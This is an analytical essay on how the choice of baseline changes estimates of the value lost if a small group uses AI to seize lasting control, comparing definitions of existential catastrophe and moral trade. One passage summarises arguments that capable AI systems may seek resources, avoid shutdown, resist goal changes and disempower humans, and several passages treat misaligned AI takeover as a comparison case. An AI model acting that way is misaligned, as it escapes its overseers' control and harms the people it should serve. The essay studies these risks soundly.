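# Choosing the baseline when judging how much value concentrated AI power destroys

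## What a claim of lost value compares

The value that concentrated AI power destroys is the difference in value between a future where a person or small group has used AI to take lasting control and another future used for comparison, called the baseline. Writers often leave the baseline implicit, but the estimate depends heavily on it, because possible baselines range from a world that shares power wisely to one where AI systems have taken control from humans altogether.

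Suppose that a dozen executives and officials control the only superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Their systems do nearly all the work, and everyone else lives very well on payments from the state. Elections still take place, but no vote changes anything that matters. The dozen decide on war and investment, who may settle other planets and what kinds of minds to build. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, sketched a similar world in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. In her version, candidates compete over the size of the handouts, voters go along because they are getting rich, and a few oligarchs decide everything else.

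One observer calls this a disaster because she compares it with a world that has the same wealth and technology, but where billions of people argue, bargain and change their minds about how to use them. A second observer compares it with the world as it is, where over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. This observer calls the dozen's regime a mixed result because it has ended that poverty but taken away whatever say people had. The third calls it a rescue because he believes that without the dozen, rival developers would have raced until their AI systems seized control from everyone. The three may agree on every fact about life under the regime, and even on what makes a life good, but they reach different verdicts because they compare the regime with different alternatives.

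In the interview, Hadshar judged that even an enlightened welfare state would be "a lot less good than it could have been" with proper representation and good deliberation. She sides with the first observer, at least in that sentence.

### Who decides, and for how long

This report takes its definition of concentrated AI power from *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's 2025 problem profile for 80,000 Hours: a small number of people have "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". No country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1% (Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes about 0.6%), so even a coup in a powerful country would be only a step towards concentrated AI power. Hadshar also limits the term to human rulers, though she concedes that the boundary is blurry, since many scenarios would leave power partly with people and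 partly with AI systems.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a different test, under which AI must enable one actor or a few to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes structurally entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The dozen meet both this test and the first, but rulers who left some important decisions to others might meet only this one.

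Neither definition settles how good the resulting future would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause civilisational disaster, argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Showing that the future would be bad therefore takes a separate argument, which needs a baseline to compare that future with.

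A claim of lost value also needs a duration. A thirty-year dictatorship does great harm to the people under it, but thirty years is a tiny fraction of the history of a civilisation that lasts a million years. The large claims about lost value therefore depend on lock-in. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can keep changing after lock-in. For example, a regime could rewrite its laws every decade even if its founding had fixed roughly where history would end up.

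Past rulers could not do this because they died, misjudged events and lost control of their successors. MacAskill describes how AI could remove those limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might live on indefinitely as digital minds. They might also design the next generation to approve of them, which would leave little need for surveillance. MacAskill thinks a world dictatorship would make lock-in more likely but not certain, since the dictator might reflect at length or hand power back.

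### The scale from 0 to 1

Comparing futures requires a common unit. MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell put the extinction of all Earth-originating life at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over how well things could go. A future could score above 1, since something better is conceivable, or below 0 if it contained enough suffering to be worse than extinction.

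In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define the points in between using choices between gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. It is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction. A wide variety of moral views allow such comparisons, but some do not.

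A world can score low on this scale without being wretched. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth and beyond it, and argue that even this could fall far short of what is possible. One reason is its size. On a linear view of value, where using twice the resources well is always twice as good, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than a flourishing solar system. On a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, the common-sense utopia might come close to 1, although Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most plausible bounded views are hard to satisfy too. So a careful judge could score the future of the dozen's subjects at 0.05 even if they were living through the happiest period in human history.

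Nobody knows in advance whether the dozen would be kind, negligent or cruel, so their regime gets an expected value, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If there is an even chance of decent stewards, who produce a future worth 0.3, and selfish ones, who produce 0.02, the expected value is 0.16. If the chance of selfish rulers is instead 40%, with a 10% chance of sadistic ones whose future is worth −0.5, the expected value drops to about 0.11. These numbers are invented, but 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect bad rulers (people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits, and secure power corrupts). It also gives weaker reasons for hope, such as that rulers who can never lose power have less to gain from repression. The baseline is nearly always uncertain too, and when it is, it also needs an expected value.

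### Two measures of loss

Write V for the expected value of a future on this scale. The loss from concentrated AI power can then mean either of two quantities:

absolute loss = V(baseline) − V(concentration)

proportional loss = [V(baseline) − V(concentration)] / V(baseline)

A negative result is a gain. The two measures can rank cases in opposite orders. If the baseline is worth 0.90 and concentration 0.60, the absolute loss is 0.30 and the proportional loss is one third. If the baseline is worth 0.05 and concentration 0.02, the absolute loss is only 0.03, but the proportional loss is 60%. This happens because proportional loss is divided by the baseline, so when the baseline is small, even a small absolute loss can be a large share of it.

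Many people in this debate hold views that put them in the second situation. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future we should expect if it does is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. On those views, if that expected future is the baseline, concentrated AI power can destroy at most 10% of the value of the best feasible future, unless it leads to something worse than extinction. It could still destroy all of the value in the baseline.

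Someone deciding where to spend money or effort mostly needs the absolute loss. If a project shifts one percentage point of probability from concentration to the baseline, its expected gain is 0.01 times the absolute loss, or 0.003 in the first example and 0.0003 in the second. The proportional loss measures what share of humanity's prospects would be gone, and some definitions of existential catastrophe set their threshold as such a share.

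The size of a proportional change depends on what it is divided by. MacAskill and Trammell also use proportional changes, but they divide by the shortfall from 1 rather than by the baseline. They calculate that if the chance of survival is 80% and the value of the future given survival is 10%, one more percentage point of value does 8 times as much good as one more point of survival. With the same starting figures, closing 1% of each shortfall makes the ratio 36.

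The proportional measure also depends much more than the absolute one on where zero is set. Extinction is one possible zero, but MacAskill and Trammell consider that aliens might otherwise settle this part of the universe and use it well. An AI that filled the region with worthless structures would then be worse than extinction. For comparisons that involve such an AI, they suggest setting zero at its takeover instead. Suppose the takeover lies 0.05 below extinction. Moving zero down to that point turns the 0.05 and 0.02 of the earlier example into 0.10 and 0.07. The absolute loss is still 0.03 (rescaling the top of the scale back to 1 would change it only slightly), but the proportional loss halves, from 60% to 30%. If the baseline is worth exactly 0, the proportional loss is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

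### The baselines

Four baselines recur in arguments about concentrated AI power.

- Ideal pluralism is a future in which many people or groups with different values keep real power, and in which reflection, bargaining and institutions all work well.
- Expected pluralism is the probability-weighted average of the pluralistic futures that might really come about, including those that end in war, bad bargains or stagnation.
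- Today's order carried forward is the future that would follow if power stayed about as unequally distributed as it is now.
- A misaligned takeover is one in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans.

An AI system is misaligned, in the narrow sense, when its goals differ from the ones its developers wanted. This may happen because developers train a system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* explains that almost any long-term goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and resist changes to its goals, and that a system that expected humans to interfere might disempower them first. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, uses "misaligned" more broadly, for goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users,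 or society more broadly". By that definition, an AI that served the dozen faithfully could count as misaligned, because society wanted something else. The narrower sense keeps the dozen's regime distinct from the alternative it is compared with.

People who call the dozen's regime a rescue usually assume that a misaligned AI takeover would be worth close to nothing. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He leans, with reservations, towards thinking that AI systems in control would do less badly than the sort of human who seizes power. If Davidson is right, the third observer's verdict does not follow from his own baseline.

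The remaining baselines differ in kind as well as in content. Ideal pluralism is a best case, expected pluralism is an average case, and today's order starts from a present level. It is easy to switch between them without noticing, and a toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* gives an idea of how much that can matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the product is one half to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Against that best case, a concentrated future worth 0.02 loses 0.46, or 96%. Against the average, it loses about 0.01, or 36%. The average is itself higher than the typical outcome because a few very good futures pull it up. Half of the futures in the model are worth less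 than 0.01, so the concentrated future would be better than most of them.

No evidence shows that real futures follow this distribution, and the model does not separate pluralistic futures from others. It does show that an argument about the best that shared power could achieve cannot replace an argument about what shared power would achieve on average.

Anyone who uses the present as the baseline has to extend it into a future before comparing it with the dozen's regime, which might last for millions of years. MacAskill does this when he compares today's world with the common-sense utopia. He imagines a "present-day future" that keeps the most relevant features of today's world and lasts just as long as the utopia. He counts only human lives, which leaves out the tens of billions of farmed animals whose suffering, according to him and Moorhouse, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human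 wellbeing.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours uses all four baselines. She warns that concentration could make humanity "miss out on really good futures", which is a best-case comparison. She allows that rulers who cared about ethics might reflect more than people would "in a default world", which is closer to an average case. She compares with the present when she notes that most people might live in far better material conditions than the very richest do now, and with an AI takeover when she considers that a single developer might face less pressure to skimp on safety. Each point is reasonable, but they cannot simply be added up because each uses a different baseline.

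When she published the profile, she wrote that she wished people better understood what is bad about extreme power concentration, though she found this less pressing than some other open questions. She was moved most by the common-sense view that the prospect sounds bad and by an aesthetic dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, and she admitted that this was woolly. She knew of more elaborate arguments on both sides. Some people think concentration is acceptable because it may be the only way to stop an AI takeover, or because any dictator would eventually reflect and pursue the good. Others think a lone dictator might be too idiosyncratic, or reflect too little on morality, to avoid losing most of the future's value. The argument about stopping a takeover is compatible with the one about a dictator's failings, because the dozen could be better than a misaligned AI and still throw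 away most of what a freer world would have achieved.

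## The comparison built into definitions of existential catastrophe

Anyone who thinks the dozen would throw away most of the future is likely to call their takeover an existential catastrophe. Philosophers use the term for human extinction and for events that leave people alive but ruin humanity's prospects, and a permanent dictatorship is one of their standard examples. An event qualifies if it takes away a large enough share of something, but the main definitions differ on what that something is, so each has its own baseline.

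### What humanity could have reached

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk and gave its best-known definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he calls a risk existential if it could prematurely end intelligent life that originated on Earth or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Potential refers to what could happen, so the baseline is close to the best achievable future.

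The dozen would fit best in a class that Bostrom calls flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature but realises only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot correct this later. One of his examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Another class, permanent stagnation, includes a plateau somewhat above today's level of technology. This would still be an existential catastrophe even if people lived better than they do now for as long as the Earth lasts.

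Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains this as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" where civilisation survives but has little or no value. He leaves the threshold vague, but most of the potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as accepting that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then merely locking in the present state would count. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-term result is still catastrophic. So carrying today's order forward, the baseline that made the dozen's regime look like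 a mixed result, could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom mixes what would happen with what could. He writes that to calculate the loss from an existential catastrophe, one must consider how much value "would come to exist in its absence", which sounds like a forecast. But he then uses a figure for capacity. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. From this he infers that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If humanity would in fact realise only a tenth of that capacity, the same cut is worth 10 million. That is still a huge number, but nine tenths of the original figure would be lives that could exist but would not.

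### A regime that humanity might escape

Five years before *The Precipice*, Ord helped write a definition with a different baseline. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts from a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. A definition that counted only extinction would make the eruption the catastrophe, even though most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that it was only a matter of time until something killed everyone. Bostrom's definition handles this case well, since the takeover permanently destroyed the potential.

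Their next case is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is no longer clear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. People have the same reasons to prevent it as before, so it seems wrong to say that it isn't one. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was not permanent, so it also seems odd to say that it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary", and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

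The baseline is now what people could expect just before the event, counting both good and bad outcomes. Suppose that humanity's expected value on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.50 before the takeover and 0.05 after it. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe, whatever happens later. If humanity later loses its chance of escape and expected value drops to 0.005, that is another existential catastrophe, because it removes 90% of what remained. The second loss is only a tenth as large as the first in absolute terms, but it is measured against a lower baseline. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises sharply, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe. They add that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe would also be a catastrophe.

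If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, an event can destroy almost all expected value without reducing potential. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of the best feasible future, worth 1, and a 50% chance of a future worth 0. A dictatorship worth 0 then takes over, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it and restores the earlier prospects. Expected value falls by 99%, from 0.50 to 0.005, but the best feasible future remains possible. An event can also destroy most of humanity's potential while barely reducing expected value. Suppose humanity is almost sure to get a future worth 0.10 but has a one in a thousand chance of the best one. If some event closes off that chance, potential falls from 1 to 0.10, while expected value falls by less than 1%.

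| Event | Best possible future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow | stays at 1 | falls from 0.50 to 0.005 |
| Loss of a one in a thousand chance of the best future | falls from 1 to 0.10 | falls from 0.1009 to 0.10 |

Losing the long shot destroys 90% of the potential but less than 1% of the expected value. Someone who argues that the dozen would rule out the best a free world could achieve might be describing this kind of loss.

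### Greaves's survey of the definitions

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) first asks whether to judge an event by how things turn out (*ex post*) or by the prospects at the time (*ex ante*). Judged by how things turn out, a takeover that everyone expected to be permanent was not an existential catastrophe if the regime collapsed after a decade. Trivial acts can also count as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, though she does not think this refutes the approach. She prefers to judge by prospects, using the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

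Her version of the test can be written as follows:

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

V is the value of what happens. E(V) is its expected value on the evidence so far, E_C(V) is its expected value if the event C occurs, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if E(V) − E_C(V) is greater than α × (E(V) − E_X(V)), where α is a chosen fraction. If extinction has value 0, this means that C removes more than a fraction α of the value we currently expect. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. A fall in expected value from 0.05 to 0.02 is a 60% loss, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

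The phrase "if the event C occurs" raises a difficulty, which Greaves illustrates with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over, and people hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Suppose that ordinary people, on their evidence, should give permanence a 10% probability, and that the future is worth 0.02 if the regime is permanent and 0.22 if it is not. The future's expected value is then 0.20. Later, people discover convincing evidence that the regime is permanent. If they update their probabilities in the usual way (conditioning), the expected value drops to 0.02, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened.

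Greaves's remedy is counterfactual imaging. Imaging on an event takes each possible world in which the event does not happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would have resulted if it had. Whatever the event would not change stays the same. Finding evidence of permanence does not make a regime permanent, so imaging moves the probability of a world with a fragile regime to one where the regime is still fragile but the evidence is misleading. The probability of permanence stays at 10%, and expected value stays at 0.20. Imaging on the original takeover gives a very different result, because the takeover changes what happens next. The method therefore separates the harm an event causes from the evidence it provides about harm already done.

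Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, and Greaves also considers that option. The objective chance of recovery in Secret lock-in was already tiny when people made their discovery, so the discovery would not lower it. She hesitates because objective chances vary with the level of description, and it is unclear whether they should come from psychology, social science or some other theory.

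Even with imaging, present expectations are an awkward baseline for concentrated AI power because they already include the chance of it happening. Suppose the future is worth 0.10 on average if power stays shared and 0.02 if the dozen take over. If people give the takeover a 10% probability beforehand, the expected value is 0.092, and the takeover removes 78% of it. If they give it a 90% probability, the expected value is 0.028, and the takeover removes 29%. With a threshold of 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if it comes as a surprise but not if it was widely predicted, even though the resulting regime is the same. Greaves describes the general pattern, in which the arrival of a nearly certain bad outcome hardly changes expected value, while avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe. Measured against the expected value of pluralism alone, which leaves out the chance of a takeover,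 the loss is 80% in both cases.

The date of the baseline matters for a similar reason. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then expectations in 2023 already reflect it, and imaging on it does not change them. Greaves replies that one can still ask whether the dictatorship was an existential catastrophe relative to what people had reason to expect before it began.

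Greaves then considers several meanings of "potential". If it means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow does not destroy it. Perhaps nothing does, since hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible (a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom by atom). Ord considers another meaning, the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This resembles ideal pluralism, since it assumes that people will act well. Greaves objects that it assumes away the danger, because permanent dictatorship is frightening precisely as a case in which humanity does not act well. She argues that once "potential" accounts for how likely the various futures are, it amounts to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to call it that.

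This argument is persuasive as advice about which events to call catastrophes. Best-case comparisons can still be useful, because someone designing institutions may want to know how much better than expected things could go. These comparisons measure the room for improvement, but the dozen can only destroy improvements that would otherwise have had some chance of happening.

### A baseline for decisions

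Definitions of catastrophe compare the world before and after an event, but someone with money or time to spend needs to compare actions. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, take as their baseline an action that changes nothing, in which one simply wastes the time or money under one's control. They write the gain in expected value from any other action x as:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

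- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action x.
- Pb is that probability under the baseline action b.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes action x and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- Kb is the same expected value under the baseline action.

The formula treats existential catastrophe as worth 0, so the expected value of an action is P times K. Subtracting PbKb from PxKx and rearranging gives the two terms. MacAskill and Assadi call the first, (Px − Pb)Kb, existential impact. It is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. They call the second, Px(Kx − Kb), trajectory impact, which is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe does not occur.

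Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If bioterrorism is the only existential risk and Kb is set at 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

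ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government saves 1% of the future's value but destroys 5%, so it makes the future worse in expectation. It would break even if the bioweapons posed a 5% risk of extinction. Both the gain and the loss are shares of the value we should expect if humanity survives without the world government, which may be far below the value of the best feasible future. If that expected value is 0.10 on the 0 to 1 scale, the net loss is 0.004. The estimate of how good the future will be therefore changes the size of the absolute loss but not its sign.

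This example is directly relevant to arguments for concentrating power to keep people safe. Anyone making such an argument has to estimate how much value the concentration would destroy in the worlds that would have survived without it, which here make up 99% of the total. Losing a smaller percentage of the value in nearly all futures can be worse than losing all of it in a few.

The inactive baseline also differs from expected pluralism. If nobody acts, power may stay shared or the dozen may take over, and Pb and Kb average over both possibilities. A project to prevent the takeover therefore gets credit only for how much it changes the takeover's probability. The formula measures the effect of a decision, so judging how bad the takeover would be requires a separate comparison.

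### Maxipok, Dichotomy and the yes-or-no label

Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule for acting on behalf of humanity: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours the world government, because it raises that probability from 99% to 100%. A 5% loss of value is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, so it does not count. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best. Arepo (2022) complains in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that it has since come to resemble an absolute principle, without any rigorous defence of the change.

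MacAskill and Assadi think the best defence of Maxipok would be a claim they call Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one worth next to nothing and one of very high value, with little probability in between, and that no action can move futures outside them. If this were true, nearly all the good anyone could do would come from moving probability from the low cluster to the high one. Bostrom himself acknowledged, in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

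MacAskill and Assadi's first example of why Dichotomy looks doubtful is concentrated AI power. A permanent dictator might want to maximise the good, maximise the bad, or do anything in between. One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation past some ethical threshold will drift towards the best kind of society. But a dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or could avoid hearing moral arguments in order to keep the same goals. Another defence appeals to an upper bound on value, which MacAskill and Assadi also find inadequate. A third is that the best use of resources produces at least a thousand times more value than the average of most other likely uses. They are agnostic about that claim but note that it would not be enough, because several groups might divide up space and only some might put their share to the best use. If those groups held 30% of the resources, the future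 would achieve roughly 30% of the possible value, which is far from either cluster.

This last reply is most convincing for pluralistic futures. A single ruler could also divide resources between good and mediocre uses, but an intermediate result is much more likely in a world with many independent owners. So even someone who thinks the dozen would produce either a very good future or a nearly worthless one should hesitate to assume the same of a pluralistic future. Uncertainty about which distribution is right also makes intermediate results more likely, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with more spread-out ones usually puts some probability in the middle.

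If many futures have intermediate value, a yes-or-no label loses important information. Suppose the dozen's regime is worth 0.05. It destroys 94% of the value compared with ideal pluralism at 0.90, and half compared with expected pluralism at 0.10. If a loss of 90% is the threshold for an existential catastrophe, the regime qualifies on the first comparison but not on the second, and someone who hears only the label cannot tell which comparison was used. Arepo similarly complains that the term leaves unclear how much welfare must be lost for a populated future to qualify. The term can even apply to a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies and never spreads further.

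The label can also reverse a decision. A policy might make extinction four percentage points less likely, the dozen's regime five points more likely, and expected pluralism one point less likely. If the regime counts as an existential catastrophe, the policy raises the total probability of catastrophe by one point, so Maxipok forbids it. If the regime counts as an OK outcome, the policy lowers that total by four points, so Maxipok favours it. The change in expected value is the same under either label. The policy adds 0.05 × 0.05 and subtracts 0.01 × 0.10, for a small gain of 0.0015.

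Calling an event an existential catastrophe also doesn't mean that it is worse than its alternative. Bostrom points out that one existential catastrophe may be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. The observer who called the dozen's regime a rescue could therefore agree that it was an existential catastrophe without changing his mind.

### Whose values set the scale

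All these calculations assume that someone can say how valuable a future is. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), the catastrophic risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to building that judgement into the definition of existential catastrophe. They argue that Bostrom's definition, Ord's and the one based on expected value all focus excessively on future value, and treat the loss of that value as the tragedy, rather than the suffering or death of people who exist. They trace this to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three contested views. Transhumanism sees value in developing beyond the human condition. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing, including that of people who do not exist yet. Strong longtermism gives priority to the long-run effects of what people do now.

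Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a world in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect that few people would put the two in one category. They do not think that leaving "value" or "potential" undefined solves the problem, because writers then fill in their own ideals, often without noticing. They also find Ord's plan circular. He proposes that humanity make itself safe first and decide what its potential is afterwards, in a "Long Reflection", but people need some idea of what they are protecting to know which risks to remove. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes and probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

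The separation works well for extinction, since people can estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without agreeing on why that would be bad. It works less well for concentrated AI power. Researchers can estimate how likely the dozen are to take over and how long they would last, but whether the result is a catastrophe depends on what makes a society good. Greaves observes that the only purely descriptive definitions available are limited to extinction, and these exclude permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. That is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it still judges futures by their value.

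The best reply to their objection is that a comparison needs some standard of value but does not need total utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world. One can recalculate the loss with a standard that gives great weight to self-government and little to the number of people. Concern about dictatorship does not depend on the contested views either. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad would probably count a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology as an existential catastrophe.

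The reply does not justify any particular number. A 90% loss calculated from a baseline that includes trillions of future lives may shrink or vanish for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, especially if the dozen make those people rich. Anyone who reports such a figure therefore has to state the standard of value as well as the baseline. Cremer and Kemp also have an argument against the dozen that needs no estimate of future lives. They warn that giving a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species is highly risky, because no moral theory is certain enough to justify excluding everyone else's judgement. They had scholars and wealthy donors in mind, but the dozen would have far more influence than either.

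## Measured against an ideal pluralistic future

If no moral theory is certain enough to justify excluding everyone else's judgement, a good future should not depend on everyone finding the right theory. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how people who share power might reach a good future without such agreement. In their scenario, some people come to hold the right values, many others want things that take few resources, and the groups trade until each has most of what it wants. If everything went well, the result could be what they call a near-best future, worth at least 0.90. They refer to correct moral views for simplicity, but readers who doubt that there are moral facts can substitute the values they would hold after ideal reflection.

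### A minority with the right values

A near-best future could come about more simply if almost everyone with power discovered what is good and wanted to bring it about. But if reflection reliably led people to do this, it would work on dictators too, and it would matter much less whether the dozen took over. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

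They think such wide agreement is unlikely. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because they are useful for almost any goal, and this agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, a life engineered for maximum pleasure might become a uniform bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences would consider a poor life. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their views may move much further apart as they reflect more, like walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions.

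If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them without changing how they act. If there are none, ethics leaves many details open. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*, which defends markets and democracy as institutions for the far future. They reply that people who shut out unwelcome moral arguments also cut themselves off from others, which puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They acknowledge that this favours moral progress only if open debate tends to spread true ideas rather than merely catchy ones. Still, even weak pressure of this kind is an advantage of shared power, because the dozen would have no competitors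 and could ignore moral arguments without falling behind.

The trade argument requires only that a minority get ethics right and be willing to spend most of their resources on whatever turns out to be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider fractions as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. The fewer people hold power, the less likely any of them are to belong to this minority, so Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a near-best future.

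### How trade could satisfy nearly everyone

In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties feel that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, someone who hates litter might start recycling if a keen recycler agrees to stop littering.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives an example with higher stakes. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of building the first general AI and imposing its values on the future. If each scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects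 that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would guarantee each side about 60, because each would give up the things it values least.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to the whole accessible universe. Suppose most people have common-sense values, and the common-sense utopia gives them nearly everything they could want. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and therefore need as much space as they can get. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other galaxies they can reach. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

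A small group can gain enormously from trade. Suppose the utilitarians are right about ethics but start with 1% of all resources. Without trade, they can produce a future worth about 0.01. If they exchange their claims in the Milky Way for the distant galaxies, the future is worth almost 1, because the Milky Way is a tiny part of what they could settle. The majority gives up only places it had little use for. The utilitarians could also offer the majority earlier benefits, such as help for people alive today, if they don't mind waiting for their own share.

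Groups could also trade because they differ in their attitudes to risk, or because some want rocky planets to live on while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy two groups at once. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

All this works best if satisfying most people's wants takes only a small share of cosmic resources. Ordinary self-interested wants seem to fit this, since a second house adds less to most people's lives than the first. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some people might want to collect galaxies or have endless copies of themselves. Today's rich aren't especially generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6%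 of that income.

### What has to go right

The utilitarians in this example get their galaxies only if the parties can enforce their deal and want compatible things. The parties must also not carry out threats against each other or ban what the minority values most. Finally, nobody can have locked in a worse future before the parties are able to trade.

If nobody can enforce the deal, the majority can take over the utilitarians' claims in the Milky Way and still keep the other galaxies, which makes the future worth 0.01 or less instead of almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could check compliance across great distances. Sending representatives to the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and getting their decisions back could take 110 million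 years. Whoever controls a distant galaxy might also destroy any inspectors sent there. Tomasik suggests that the parties settle their shares before the first spacecraft leave, or that every galaxy contain factions balanced enough to keep one another in check.

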